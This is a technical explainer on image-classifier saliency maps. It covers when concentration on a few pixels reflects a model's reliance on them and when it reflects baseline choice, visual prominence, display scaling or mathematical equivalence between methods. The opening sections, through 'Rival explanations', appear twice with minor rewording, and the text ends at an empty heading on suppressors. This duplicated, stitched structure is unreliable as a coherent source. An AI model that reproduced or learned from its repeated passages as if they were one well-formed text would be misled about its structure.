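# Saliency maps that concentrate on a few pixels, and what they show about a model's reliance on them

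## What a concentrated saliency map shows and what it leaves open

A saliency map is an image that gives every pixel of another image a number for its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers make such maps mostly for image classifiers, neural networks that take in a photograph or a medical scan and return a label. Nobody can read the reasons for a label directly off a network's millions of weights, so a picture of the pixels that mattered is an attractive substitute. It usually takes the form of a heatmap, with the strongest colours on the most important pixels. (The same term also names predictions of where people look in a picture, which is a separate subject.)

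When a saliency map puts nearly all the importance on a few pixels, or several methods pick the same few, the model may rely on those pixels. These patterns can also have other causes. Some methods give high values to bright or sharp-edged pixels whatever the model has learned, methods with similar formulas tend to agree with each other, and a colour scale can hide most of a map.

### The score and the methods that explain it

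For an image x, a classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the score as the logit, the raw value before the network converts the values of all classes into probabilities. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the probability instead. The choice matters because the probability of "bicycle" also rises when the logit for "motorcycle" falls, so a map of the probability can highlight pixels that only lower the logit of another class.

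An attribution method assigns each input feature a number, φᵢ, for its importance to one output. In the formulas below, S is the score, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and x′ is the baseline, an image that represents the absence of information (such as all black, the mean colour, or a blur).

The simplest method takes the gradient of the score:

φᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map shows how fast the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature can have a large effect overall and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off. This is known as saturation. They also found that the gradient at a single pixel fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, reduces this fluctuation by averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies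 of the image.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value estimates how much that value contributes to the output, compared with a value of zero, treating the network as linear. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes this as a local linear approximation and tries it on the class "fireboat".

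Integrated gradients follows the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up exactly to S(x) − S(x′), so they divide the rise in score from baseline to image among the pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In its basic rule, neuron i receives

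Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₗ zₗⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the part of neuron j's input that comes from i. The total stays the same at every layer. What one learns is the share of the score that traces back to each pixel through the network's connections, under the chosen rule.

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, whose feature maps Aₖ are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected various patterns:

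L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aₖ by αₖ, the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ, averaged over the grid. It then adds the weighted maps, and ReLU sets negative values in the sum to zero. The result shows which regions contain patterns that raise the score. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so a Grad-CAM map cannot single out individual pixels.

The remaining methods change the image and watch the score. Occlusion replaces one patch p at a time with a baseline value:

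φₚ = S(x) − S(x with p replaced)

It measures how far the score falls when that patch goes and everything else stays. LIME cuts the image into segments, masks random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores:

S(masked image) ≈ φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and samples close to the original image weigh more. The question is which segments best predict the score across partly masked copies. SHAP keeps the same additive form but takes its numbers from game theory. If v(T) is the score when only the features in the set T are present, then

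φᵢ = the average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) over all orders of arrival

where T holds the features that arrive before i. SHAP therefore asks what a feature adds on average when features arrive in random order.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a map's total importance falls on few pixels. One can report the share held by the top pixels, or use the Gini index, which Chalasani and colleagues apply to the absolute values of the attributions. Sort the d absolute values upwards, from a₁ to the largest, and compute

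G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (aₖ / total) · ((d − k + 0.5) / d)

Take a map of five pixels with the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 9). The total is 10. The three zeros contribute nothing to the sum. The fourth pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the fifth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76. A uniform map gives 0. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/d, which a map reaches when one pixel holds everything: 0.8 for five pixels, and practically 1 for a photograph. (Chalasani and colleagues give 1.0 for that case, which their own formula only approaches.)

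The Gini index G doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so forty in one clump and forty scattered across the image give the same value. Multiplying every attribution by a thousand also leaves G unchanged, so a high G doesn't show how much of the score depends on the bright pixels.

### Four meanings of "the model relies on these pixels"

A model relies on certain pixels if its output depends on their content under a stated change to them. The change has to be stated because different changes correspond to different claims. People who read a concentrated map as showing reliance may mean that small changes to the pixels move the score (sensitivity), that the decision stays the same when all other pixels are masked (sufficiency), or that the decision changes when the pixels are removed (necessity). They may also mean that the pixels carry information about the true label, which is a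 claim about the data as much as about the model.

Suppose a classifier labels a side-on photograph of a bicycle "bicycle". The label may well stay the same if we mask everything except the front wheel. It may also stay the same if we erase only the front wheel, because the rear wheel and the frame are still visible. In that case, the front wheel is sufficient for the label but not necessary. If the classifier also has a "tandem" class, the second saddle of a tandem can be necessary but not sufficient. Erasing it changes the label to "bicycle", but the saddle alone in a grey image is hardly enough for "tandem".

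Sensitivity can differ from both. A tiny change to some mortar lines in the wall might shift the score, even though painting over them doesn't change the label. The wheels might have gradients near zero because the score has saturated, even though erasing both wheels would lower it sharply.

The rack behind the bicycle carries information about the label, since racks and bicycles tend to appear together, but a given model may ignore it. If the model does use it, the rack is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter (a bicycle on a mountain path has no rack). A model can also depend on a feature that, by itself, carries no information about the label. If one measurement is the signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a good model subtracts the second from the first. The noise measurement is then called a suppressor. Chalasani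 and colleagues measure dependence by a feature's weight in the model, and information by the feature's average product with the label, which they call its directed strength. They argue that ordinary training of one-layer networks can leave many weak features with sizeable weights.

An attribution does not settle which of these claims holds, as two toy models with two inputs make plain. One computes x₁x₂ and needs both inputs. The other computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and needs either. Both output 1 when x = (1, 1), and the decision is "yes" whenever the output exceeds one half. With zero as the baseline:

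| | Needs both: x₁x₂ | Needs either: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Is each input necessary? | yes | no |
| Is each input sufficient? | no | yes |

Integrated gradients gives identical maps for the two models in the last two rows, even though they have opposite answers. Occlusion distinguishes the models, but it assigns zero to both inputs of the second, whose output depends only on those inputs.

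Some methods are designed to test sufficiency or necessity directly. Sarpong and Commey describe Anchors, which searches for a rule about the input under which the model's decision stays the same with high probability, and this comes close to sufficiency. They also describe methods that look for a small mask whose deletion lowers the score as much as possible, which comes closer to necessity. Both kinds of test run the model on altered images, and a mostly masked photograph is unlike anything in its training data.

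### Rival explanations for one concentrated map

Suppose forty pixels along the rim of the front wheel account for 90% of a map's importance, and three methods all pick them. Most people would explain this as sole reliance, meaning that the model uses only the rim. The rim would then be both sufficient and necessary for the model's prediction.

The model may instead use the rim along with redundant evidence that the map doesn't highlight. Suppose the score is the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), an operation that many image networks contain in their pooling layers, and the input is (1, 0.99). The gradient is (1, 0), and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same result. Occlusion gives (0.01, 0), which looks the same once scaled for display. All three maps highlight only the first input, yet deleting it lowers the score by just 0.01, because the second input is almost as large.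 SHAP divides the credit almost evenly, at 0.505 and 0.495, because it also measures what each input adds when the other is absent.

Visual prominence is a different sort of explanation. The rim is bright and has sharp edges, so it would stand out whatever the model had learned. Methods that multiply by the input are the most prone to this effect. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradients contain none. These methods also never highlight a pixel whose value is zero, so if black is zero, the map for a model that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball. The images in a dataset can produce concentration in the same way. Chalasani and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are mostly black pixels, and that even ordinary models score high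 on the Gini index on that dataset. Comparing a saliency map with a control map made without the trained model, either with an edge filter or from the raw image, gives some idea of how much of the saliency map prominence could explain.

A region's prominence can be hard to separate from the model's reliance on it. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares monochrome pictures of heartbeats with pictures that have the same geometry but add a colour fill under part of the trace. For one correctly classified beat, the occlusion map for the colour picture forms a compact region over the T wave (the part of the trace where the heart muscle recovers electrically), while the map for the monochrome picture spreads into segments with no diagnostic content. Because the geometry is the same, the colour must account for the difference.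 But the colour also encodes the length of the QT interval, which bears on the diagnosis. The compact map could mean that strong colour attracts attribution, or that the model relies more on a region where the useful information is now easier to pick up. I think the second reading is at least as likely as the first.

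## What a concentrated saliency map shows and what it leaves open

A saliency map is an image that gives every pixel of another image a number for its importance to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers make such maps mostly for image classifiers, neural networks that take in a photograph or a medical scan and return a label. Nobody can read the reasons for a label directly off a network's millions of weights, so a picture of the pixels that mattered is an attractive substitute. It usually takes the form of a heatmap, with the strongest colours on the most important pixels. (The same term also names predictions of where people look in a picture, which is a separate subject.)

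When a saliency map puts nearly all the importance on a few pixels, or several methods pick the same few, the model may rely on those pixels. There are other possible explanations. Some methods give high values to bright or sharp-edged pixels whatever the model has learned, methods with similar formulas tend to agree with each other, and a colour scale can hide most of a map.

### The score and the methods that explain it

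For an image x, a classifier computes a numerical score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit as the score, which is the raw value before the network converts the values of all classes into probabilities. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the probability itself for their image models. The probability of "bicycle" also rises when the logit for "motorcycle" falls, so a map of the probability can highlight pixels that lower the "motorcycle" logit without raising the "bicycle" logit.

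An attribution method assigns each input feature a number, φᵢ, for its importance to one output. In the formulas below, S is the score, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and x′ is the baseline, an image that represents the absence of information (such as an all-black, mean-colour or blurred image).

The simplest method takes the gradient of the score:

φᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map shows how fast the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature can have a large overall effect but a small derivative because the score has already levelled off, a problem known as saturation. They also found that the gradient at a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. To reduce these fluctuations, their SmoothGrad method averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of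 the image.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value estimates how much that value contributes to the prediction, compared with a value of zero, if the network is treated as linear. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes this as a local linear approximation and tries it on the class "fireboat".

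Integrated gradients follows the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up exactly to S(x) − S(x′), the change in score from the baseline x′ to the image x, so they divide that change among the pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In its basic rule, neuron i receives

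Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₗ zₗⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the part of neuron j's input that comes from i. The total stays the same at every layer. The question is what share of the score traces back to each pixel through the network's connections, under the chosen rule.

Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer, whose feature maps Aₖ are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected various patterns:

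L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Each weight αₖ is the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ, averaged over the grid. ReLU sets negative values to zero because the map is meant to show which regions contain patterns that raise the score. Software then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image, so a Grad-CAM map cannot single out individual pixels.

The remaining methods change the image and record the score. Occlusion replaces one patch p at a time with a baseline value:

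φₚ = S(x) − S(x with p replaced)

It measures how far the score falls when that patch goes and everything else stays. LIME cuts the image into segments, masks random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores:

S(masked image) ≈ φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and samples close to the original image weigh more. The question is which segments best predict the score across partly masked copies. SHAP keeps the same additive form but takes its numbers from game theory. If v(T) is the score when only the features in the set T are present, then

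φᵢ = the average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) over all orders of arrival

where T holds the features that arrive before i. SHAP therefore asks what a feature adds on average when features arrive in random order.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a map's total importance falls on few pixels. One can report the share held by the top pixels, or use the Gini index, which Chalasani and colleagues apply to the absolute values of the attributions. Sort the d absolute values upwards, from a₁ to the largest, and compute

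G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (aₖ / total) · ((d − k + 0.5) / d)

Take a map of five pixels with the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 9). The total is 10. The three zeros contribute nothing to the sum. The fourth pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the fifth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76. A uniform map gives 0. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/d, which a map reaches when one pixel holds everything: 0.8 for five pixels, and practically 1 for a photograph. (Chalasani and colleagues give 1.0 for that case, a value their formula only approaches.)

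The Gini index does not depend on where pixels are, so forty bright pixels give the same value whether they are clumped together or scattered across the image. It also does not depend on the overall scale of the attributions, so multiplying them all by a thousand leaves G unchanged. A high Gini index therefore does not show how much of the model's score depends on the bright pixels.

### Four meanings of "the model relies on these pixels"

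A model relies on certain pixels if its output depends on their content under a stated change to them, and different changes correspond to different claims. When people say a concentrated map shows reliance, they may mean that the score is sensitive to the highlighted pixels, so that small changes there move it. They may mean that the pixels are sufficient, so that masking all the others leaves the decision unchanged, or that they are necessary, so that removing them changes it. Or they may mean that the pixels carry information about the true label, which is a claim about the data and could hold even if the model ignored them.

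Suppose a classifier labels a street photograph of a bicycle, seen from the side, "bicycle". If we mask everything except the front wheel, the label may well stay the same. It may also stay the same if we erase only the front wheel, because the rear wheel and the frame are still visible. If both happen, the front wheel is sufficient for the label but not necessary. For a classifier that also has a "tandem" class, the second saddle of a tandem may be necessary but not sufficient. Without it the label may change to "bicycle", but the saddle alone in a grey image is hardly enough for "tandem".

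A score's sensitivity to small changes in a region can differ from the effect of removing that region. A tiny change to some mortar lines in the wall might shift the score slightly, even though painting over them doesn't change the label. The wheels might have gradients near zero because the score has saturated, even though erasing both wheels would lower it sharply.

The rack carries information about the label, since racks and bicycles tend to appear together, but a given model may not use it. If the model does use it, the rack is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter (a bicycle on a mountain path has no rack). A model can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. If one measurement is the signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a good model subtracts the second from the first,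 so its output depends on the noise measurement. Such a feature is called a suppressor. Chalasani and colleagues distinguish a feature's weight in the model from its average product with the label, which they call its directed strength. They argue that ordinary training of one-layer networks can leave many weak features with sizeable weights.

Two toy models with two inputs make plain how little an attribution settles here. One computes x₁x₂ and needs both inputs. The other computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and needs either. Both output 1 when x = (1, 1), and the decision is "yes" whenever the output exceeds one half. With zero as the baseline:

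| | Needs both: x₁x₂ | Needs either: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Is each input necessary? | yes | no |
| Is each input sufficient? | no | yes |

Integrated gradients gives identical maps for two models with opposite answers in the last two rows. Occlusion gives them different maps, but it assigns zero to both inputs of the second model, even though its output depends on nothing else.

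Some methods try to test sufficiency or necessity directly. Sarpong and Commey describe Anchors, which produces a rule about the input under which the model's decision stays the same with high probability, and this is close to sufficiency. They also describe methods that look for a small region whose deletion lowers the score as much as possible, which is closer to necessity. Both kinds of method run the model on altered images, and a mostly masked photograph is unlike the images the model was trained on.

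### Rival explanations for one concentrated map

If forty pixels along the rim of the front wheel hold 90% of a map's importance, and three methods all highlight them, most people would explain this by sole reliance, meaning that the model uses the rim and nothing else. The rim would then be both sufficient and necessary for the model's prediction.

The model may instead use the rim alongside redundant evidence that the map does not highlight. For example, a model's score might be the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), an operation that many image networks use in their pooling layers. At the input (1, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same result. Occlusion gives (0.01, 0), which looks the same once scaled for display. All three maps put all the attribution on the first input, but deleting that input lowers the score by only 0.01 because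 the second is nearly as large. SHAP divides the credit almost evenly, at 0.505 and 0.495, because it also counts what each input adds when the other is absent.

Visual prominence could also explain the concentration, since the rim is bright and has sharp edges that would stand out whatever the model had learned. Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this effect. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradients contain none. These methods also never highlight a pixel whose value is zero, so if black is zero, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The images in a dataset can produce concentration in the same way. Chalasani and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are mostly black pixels, so even ordinary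 models can score high on the Gini index there. A control map made without the trained model, using an edge filter or the raw image, gives some idea of how much of a saliency map could be due to prominence.

A region's visual prominence can be hard to separate from a model's reliance on it. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares monochrome and coloured pictures of heartbeats. For one correctly classified beat, the occlusion map forms a compact region over the T wave (the part of the trace where the heart muscle recovers electrically) when the picture is in colour, but spreads into segments with no diagnostic content when it is monochrome. The two pictures match in shape, scale and position, so the study attributes the difference to colour. But the colour also encodes the length of the QT interval, which bears on the diagnosis.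 The compact map could mean that strong colour draws attribution to itself, or that the model makes more use of a region where the useful information is now easier to detect.

Two methods can also agree because they share arithmetic. Sarpong and Commey take the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) and move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Integrated gradients changes from (½, ½) to (0, 1), because only the second input now differs from the baseline. Occlusion with the same baseline also gives (0, 1). The two methods agree on a fully concentrated map because they share a baseline, even though the model needs both inputs equally. Under certain conditions, some pairs of methods are the same formula in different notation.

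### How the display can concentrate a diffuse map

The last alternative explanation for a concentrated map is the way it was drawn. Many programs follow a recipe from SmoothGrad, which *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes: take absolute values, sum over the three colour channels, cap the largest values at the 99th percentile, and scale the result to run from 0 to 1. A few pixels have far higher gradients than the average, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that without the cap, maps can come out almost entirely black. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the extreme case as close to one-hot, meaning a single lit pixel.

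The way a saliency map is scaled for display can change how concentrated it looks. In a made-up map of 10,000 pixels, 9,990 have the value 1 and ten have the value 50. The ten hold 4.8% of the total, and the Gini index is about 0.05, so the map is nearly uniform. Dividing by the maximum gives the ordinary pixels a brightness of 0.02, which the eye cannot tell from black, so the picture shows ten white dots on a dark field and hides 95% of the importance. Capping at the 99th percentile instead makes every pixel equally bright, which hides the ten outliers.

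A cut-off at the lower end is more drastic. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives a formula that uses two percentiles taken over a whole set of maps. It sets values below the lower percentile to 0 and values above the upper one to 1, and scales those in between linearly. The paper uses this to mask out the less relevant parts of an image. Applying the same formula to a single map with the lower percentile at 95 turns about 95% of the pixels black, even if all the attributions lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

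Rescaling a saliency map can change its Gini index as well as its appearance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two types of image network, takes absolute values, then applies min-max scaling to every map before computing its metrics. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. The division doesn't affect the Gini index, but the subtraction can raise it. For example, subtracting 9 from each value in the map (9, 9, 9, 10, 18) gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 9) and raises the index from 0.14 to 0.76. The change will be slight in pixel-level maps whose smallest attribution is already close to zero, but it matters when the smallest value is well above zero.

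Combining the colour channels can also hide a pixel's importance. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compare several ways to combine them on images of barley grains in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. If a pixel's three channels have attributions of +3, −3 and 0, taking the mean gives 0 and the pixel does not show up on the map, whereas taking the largest absolute value gives 3 and it stands out. If the channels cancel like this in all but a few pixels, the map will look concentrated under the mean. The sign raises a similar problem after the channels are combined, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both in absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative importance.

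Tětková and colleagues also draw one LRP map under four normalisations. When each map is scaled to its own maximum, the strongest pixel in every map gets the same shade, so a map of negligible attributions looks as strong as a map of large ones. They prefer to scale a whole set of maps to the set's 99th percentile. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains video models for diagnosing depression, scales across all the frames of a clip, fitting 98% of the attributions into the display range and treating the rest as outliers. Its maps were very smooth, whereas most still-image maps look pixelated.

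The colour palette also affects how people read a map. *See What I Mean?* (2025) shows a single LRP map in three colour schemes and describes people as looking first at the most prominent red region. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed fixes for naive displays and evaluated them in a user study, with medical diagnosis in mind. All of these display choices are made after the attributions are computed, so anyone with the raw attributions can check for their effects by computing the Gini index before any capping or scaling, but this check isn't possible from the published picture alone.

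## Mathematical results: why methods can agree without revealing reliance

When several saliency methods highlight the same few pixels, their maps are separate evidence only if the methods could have disagreed. On some models they can't, because their formulas reduce to the same expression, so the maps match regardless of what the model has learned. The same mathematics shows how methods can all highlight a few pixels on which the model depends very little.

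### Linear models: four methods, one formula

Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, and let zero be the baseline. Four common methods then assign pixel i the same number:

- Gradient times input: the derivative of the score with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives wᵢxᵢ.
- Integrated gradients: the derivative is wᵢ at every point between the baseline and the image, so the attribution is (xᵢ − 0) · wᵢ.
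- Occlusion: setting one pixel to zero removes the term wᵢxᵢ from the sum and leaves every other term as it was.
- Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP estimates): pixel i adds wᵢxᵢ whichever pixels arrive before it, so its average over all orders is also wᵢxᵢ.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves the equality for gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network like LRP, but distributes each neuron's difference from its baseline value. The Shapley case follows from a proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). That proof covers any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features.

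For a linear model, then, matching maps from all these methods count as one piece of evidence, because if forty pixels account for 90% of the importance under one method, they do under all the others.

The plain gradient gives a different result even here. Ancona and colleagues describe an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in x₂ adds far more to the final capital. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so 91% of the final capital came from x₁. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things.

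### Which equalities carry over to neural networks

Image classifiers aren't linear, but some of the equalities still hold for them. Ancona and colleagues show that the ε-rule, a version of the basic LRP rule with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, is equivalent to gradient times input with one change. In the backward pass, the ε-rule replaces the slope f′(z) of a neuron's nonlinearity f with the ratio f(z)/z.

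For a ReLU, the slope f′(z) and the ratio f(z)/z are equal, because both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP and gradient times input therefore produce the same map in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. DeepLIFT uses the ratio (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the neuron's input at the baseline. If the network has no biases (the constants that neurons add to their inputs) and f(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes every z̄ zero, so DeepLIFT gives the same map as LRP.

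Integrated gradients also agrees with these methods in a ReLU network without biases. Scaling every pixel by a positive factor scales every neuron's value by the same factor, so the same neurons stay active between the image and the zero baseline. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and its average equals its value at the image.

| Methods with identical maps (zero baseline) | Condition on the model |
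|---|---|
| Gradient times input and LRP | ReLU is the only nonlinearity |
| LRP and DeepLIFT | No biases, and f(0) = 0 for every nonlinearity |
| Gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | ReLU only, and no biases |
| All of these and occlusion | The model is linear |

Sarpong and Commey's conditions for LRP to equal gradient times input include the absence of biases, which Ancona and colleagues don't require. Whether this condition is needed depends on how LRP treats biases. Take a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), at the input (1, 1). The score is 3, and gradient times input gives (1, 1). Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, so the two inputs and the bias each receive 1. A rule that leaves the bias out divides the whole score between the inputs and gives (1.5, 1.5). Whether two maps had to match therefore depends on which version of LRP the software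 uses.

A network with a nonlinear architecture can also behave almost linearly in practice. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods were equivalent on this network, and each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its context.

The ratio f(z)/z can concentrate a map by itself. The sigmoid function has the value 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.44. A neuron whose input is near zero can therefore receive far more weight than its neighbours. On handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus nonlinearities, and that the attributions were concentrated on a few features. They suspect that this ratio is the cause. ReLU and GELU, the usual choice in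 vision transformers, don't have this problem because their ratio always stays between 0 and 1.

### How the colour code can concentrate a map

When a method multiplies by the pixel's value or compares it with zero, its attributions depend on what zero represents. Suppose a model gives four pixels a weight of 1 each, and their values are (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The score is 1.10. All four methods return wᵢxᵢ, so they attribute 0.95/1.10, or 86%, of the score to the last pixel, and the Gini index of the attributions is 0.61.

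The same picture can also be stored in an inverted code, where 0 is white and 1 is black. Its values become (0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05). Changing each weight to −1 and adding a constant of 4 gives a score of 4 − 2.90 = 1.10, and the new model assigns every picture the same score as the old one did. But the attributions are now (−0.95, −0.95, −0.95, −0.05), so the last pixel's share of the absolute total falls to 0.05/2.90, or 1.7%, and the Gini index falls to 0.23. The four methods agree under each code, but the pixels with the largest absolute attributions differ between the codes.

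The model depends equally on the four pixels under both codes. Brightening any of them by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and the plain gradient has the same size for all four. Inverting the code changed only what the pixels are compared with, from black to white. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, but integrated gradients can correct for this if the user moves the baseline to 1, which is black in the new code. The attributions are then (xᵢ − 1) · (−1), the same as under the original code.

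A constant shift has a similar effect. If we add 1 to each of the four pixels and subtract 4 from the model's constant, the score stays at 1.10 and the last pixel's share drops from 86% to 38%. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that such a shift, a common step in preparing images, can make numerous methods attribute incorrectly even though it has no effect on the model. They propose a requirement called input invariance: a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input in the way the model does. (The section on planted features covers an experiment with inverted colours.)

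In practice, a pixel value of zero often isn't black. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which makes zero mid-grey. A black background pixel can then receive as much attribution as a white stroke.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, find the same dependence in tabular data. They simulated an outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, in which X₂ averages 2, and trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases. With a zero baseline, X₂ should receive an attribution of about 2 on average. With the mean as the baseline, X₂ should receive about zero in a case where X₂ = 2, although the network uses X₂ in the same way. They argue that disagreements between methods come mostly from such differences in what the methods measure, and less from differences in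 their quality.

Researchers disagree about whether baseline dependence is a fault. Kindermans and colleagues treat the effect of a shift as unreliability. Sarpong and Commey call baseline dependence correct behaviour, as long as researchers state their baseline and don't present the map as the only possible one. Both positions support recomputing a concentrated map with a different baseline as a precaution. If the top pixel's share falls from 86% to 1.7%, the concentration came from the choice of baseline.

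### How redundant pixels disappear from a map

The previous section used the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), to show that a map can leave out redundant evidence. The same function shows why this problem has no general solution. At the input (1, 0.9) with a zero baseline, the attributions are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
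| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Gradient times input assigns the whole score to pixel 1 because the maximum returns only the larger value. Integrated gradients gives the same result because pixel 1 is larger at every point on the path from zero. But removing pixel 1 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.9. The Shapley value of pixel 1 is 0.55, the average of the 1 it contributes when it is added first and the 0.1 it contributes when it is added second. Pixel 2 contributes 0.9 when added first and 0 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.45.

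For the input (1, 0), where pixel 2 is black, gradient times input and integrated gradients again give (1, 0), but removing pixel 1 now takes the score to zero. The same fully concentrated map can therefore appear both when the model needs the highlighted pixel and when another pixel is a near-perfect substitute.

Such a map is also fragile. Raising pixel 2 from 0.9 to 1.01 changes the score by only 1% but moves the entire attribution from pixel 1 to pixel 2. With a hundred almost equal pixels, gradient times input would still assign all of the attribution to one of them, while Shapley values would assign about 1% to each.

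No pair of attributions can match all three removals in this example. Removing pixel 1 alone lowers the score by 0.1, removing pixel 2 alone doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 1. To match the single removals, the attributions would have to be 0.1 and 0, which don't add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues define a general property, Sensitivity-n, which an attribution method satisfies if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in score from removing the whole set. They prove that the methods they study satisfy this for every n only if the model is linear. On other models, occlusion satisfies it for single features, and integrated gradients satisfies it for all the features together.

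Ancona and colleagues give the example of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they set pixels to zero in the order each map ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about twenty pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the greater effect. They suggest that the pixels in the middle matter much only when several are lost together.

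### Suppressors: real reliance on an uninformative feature

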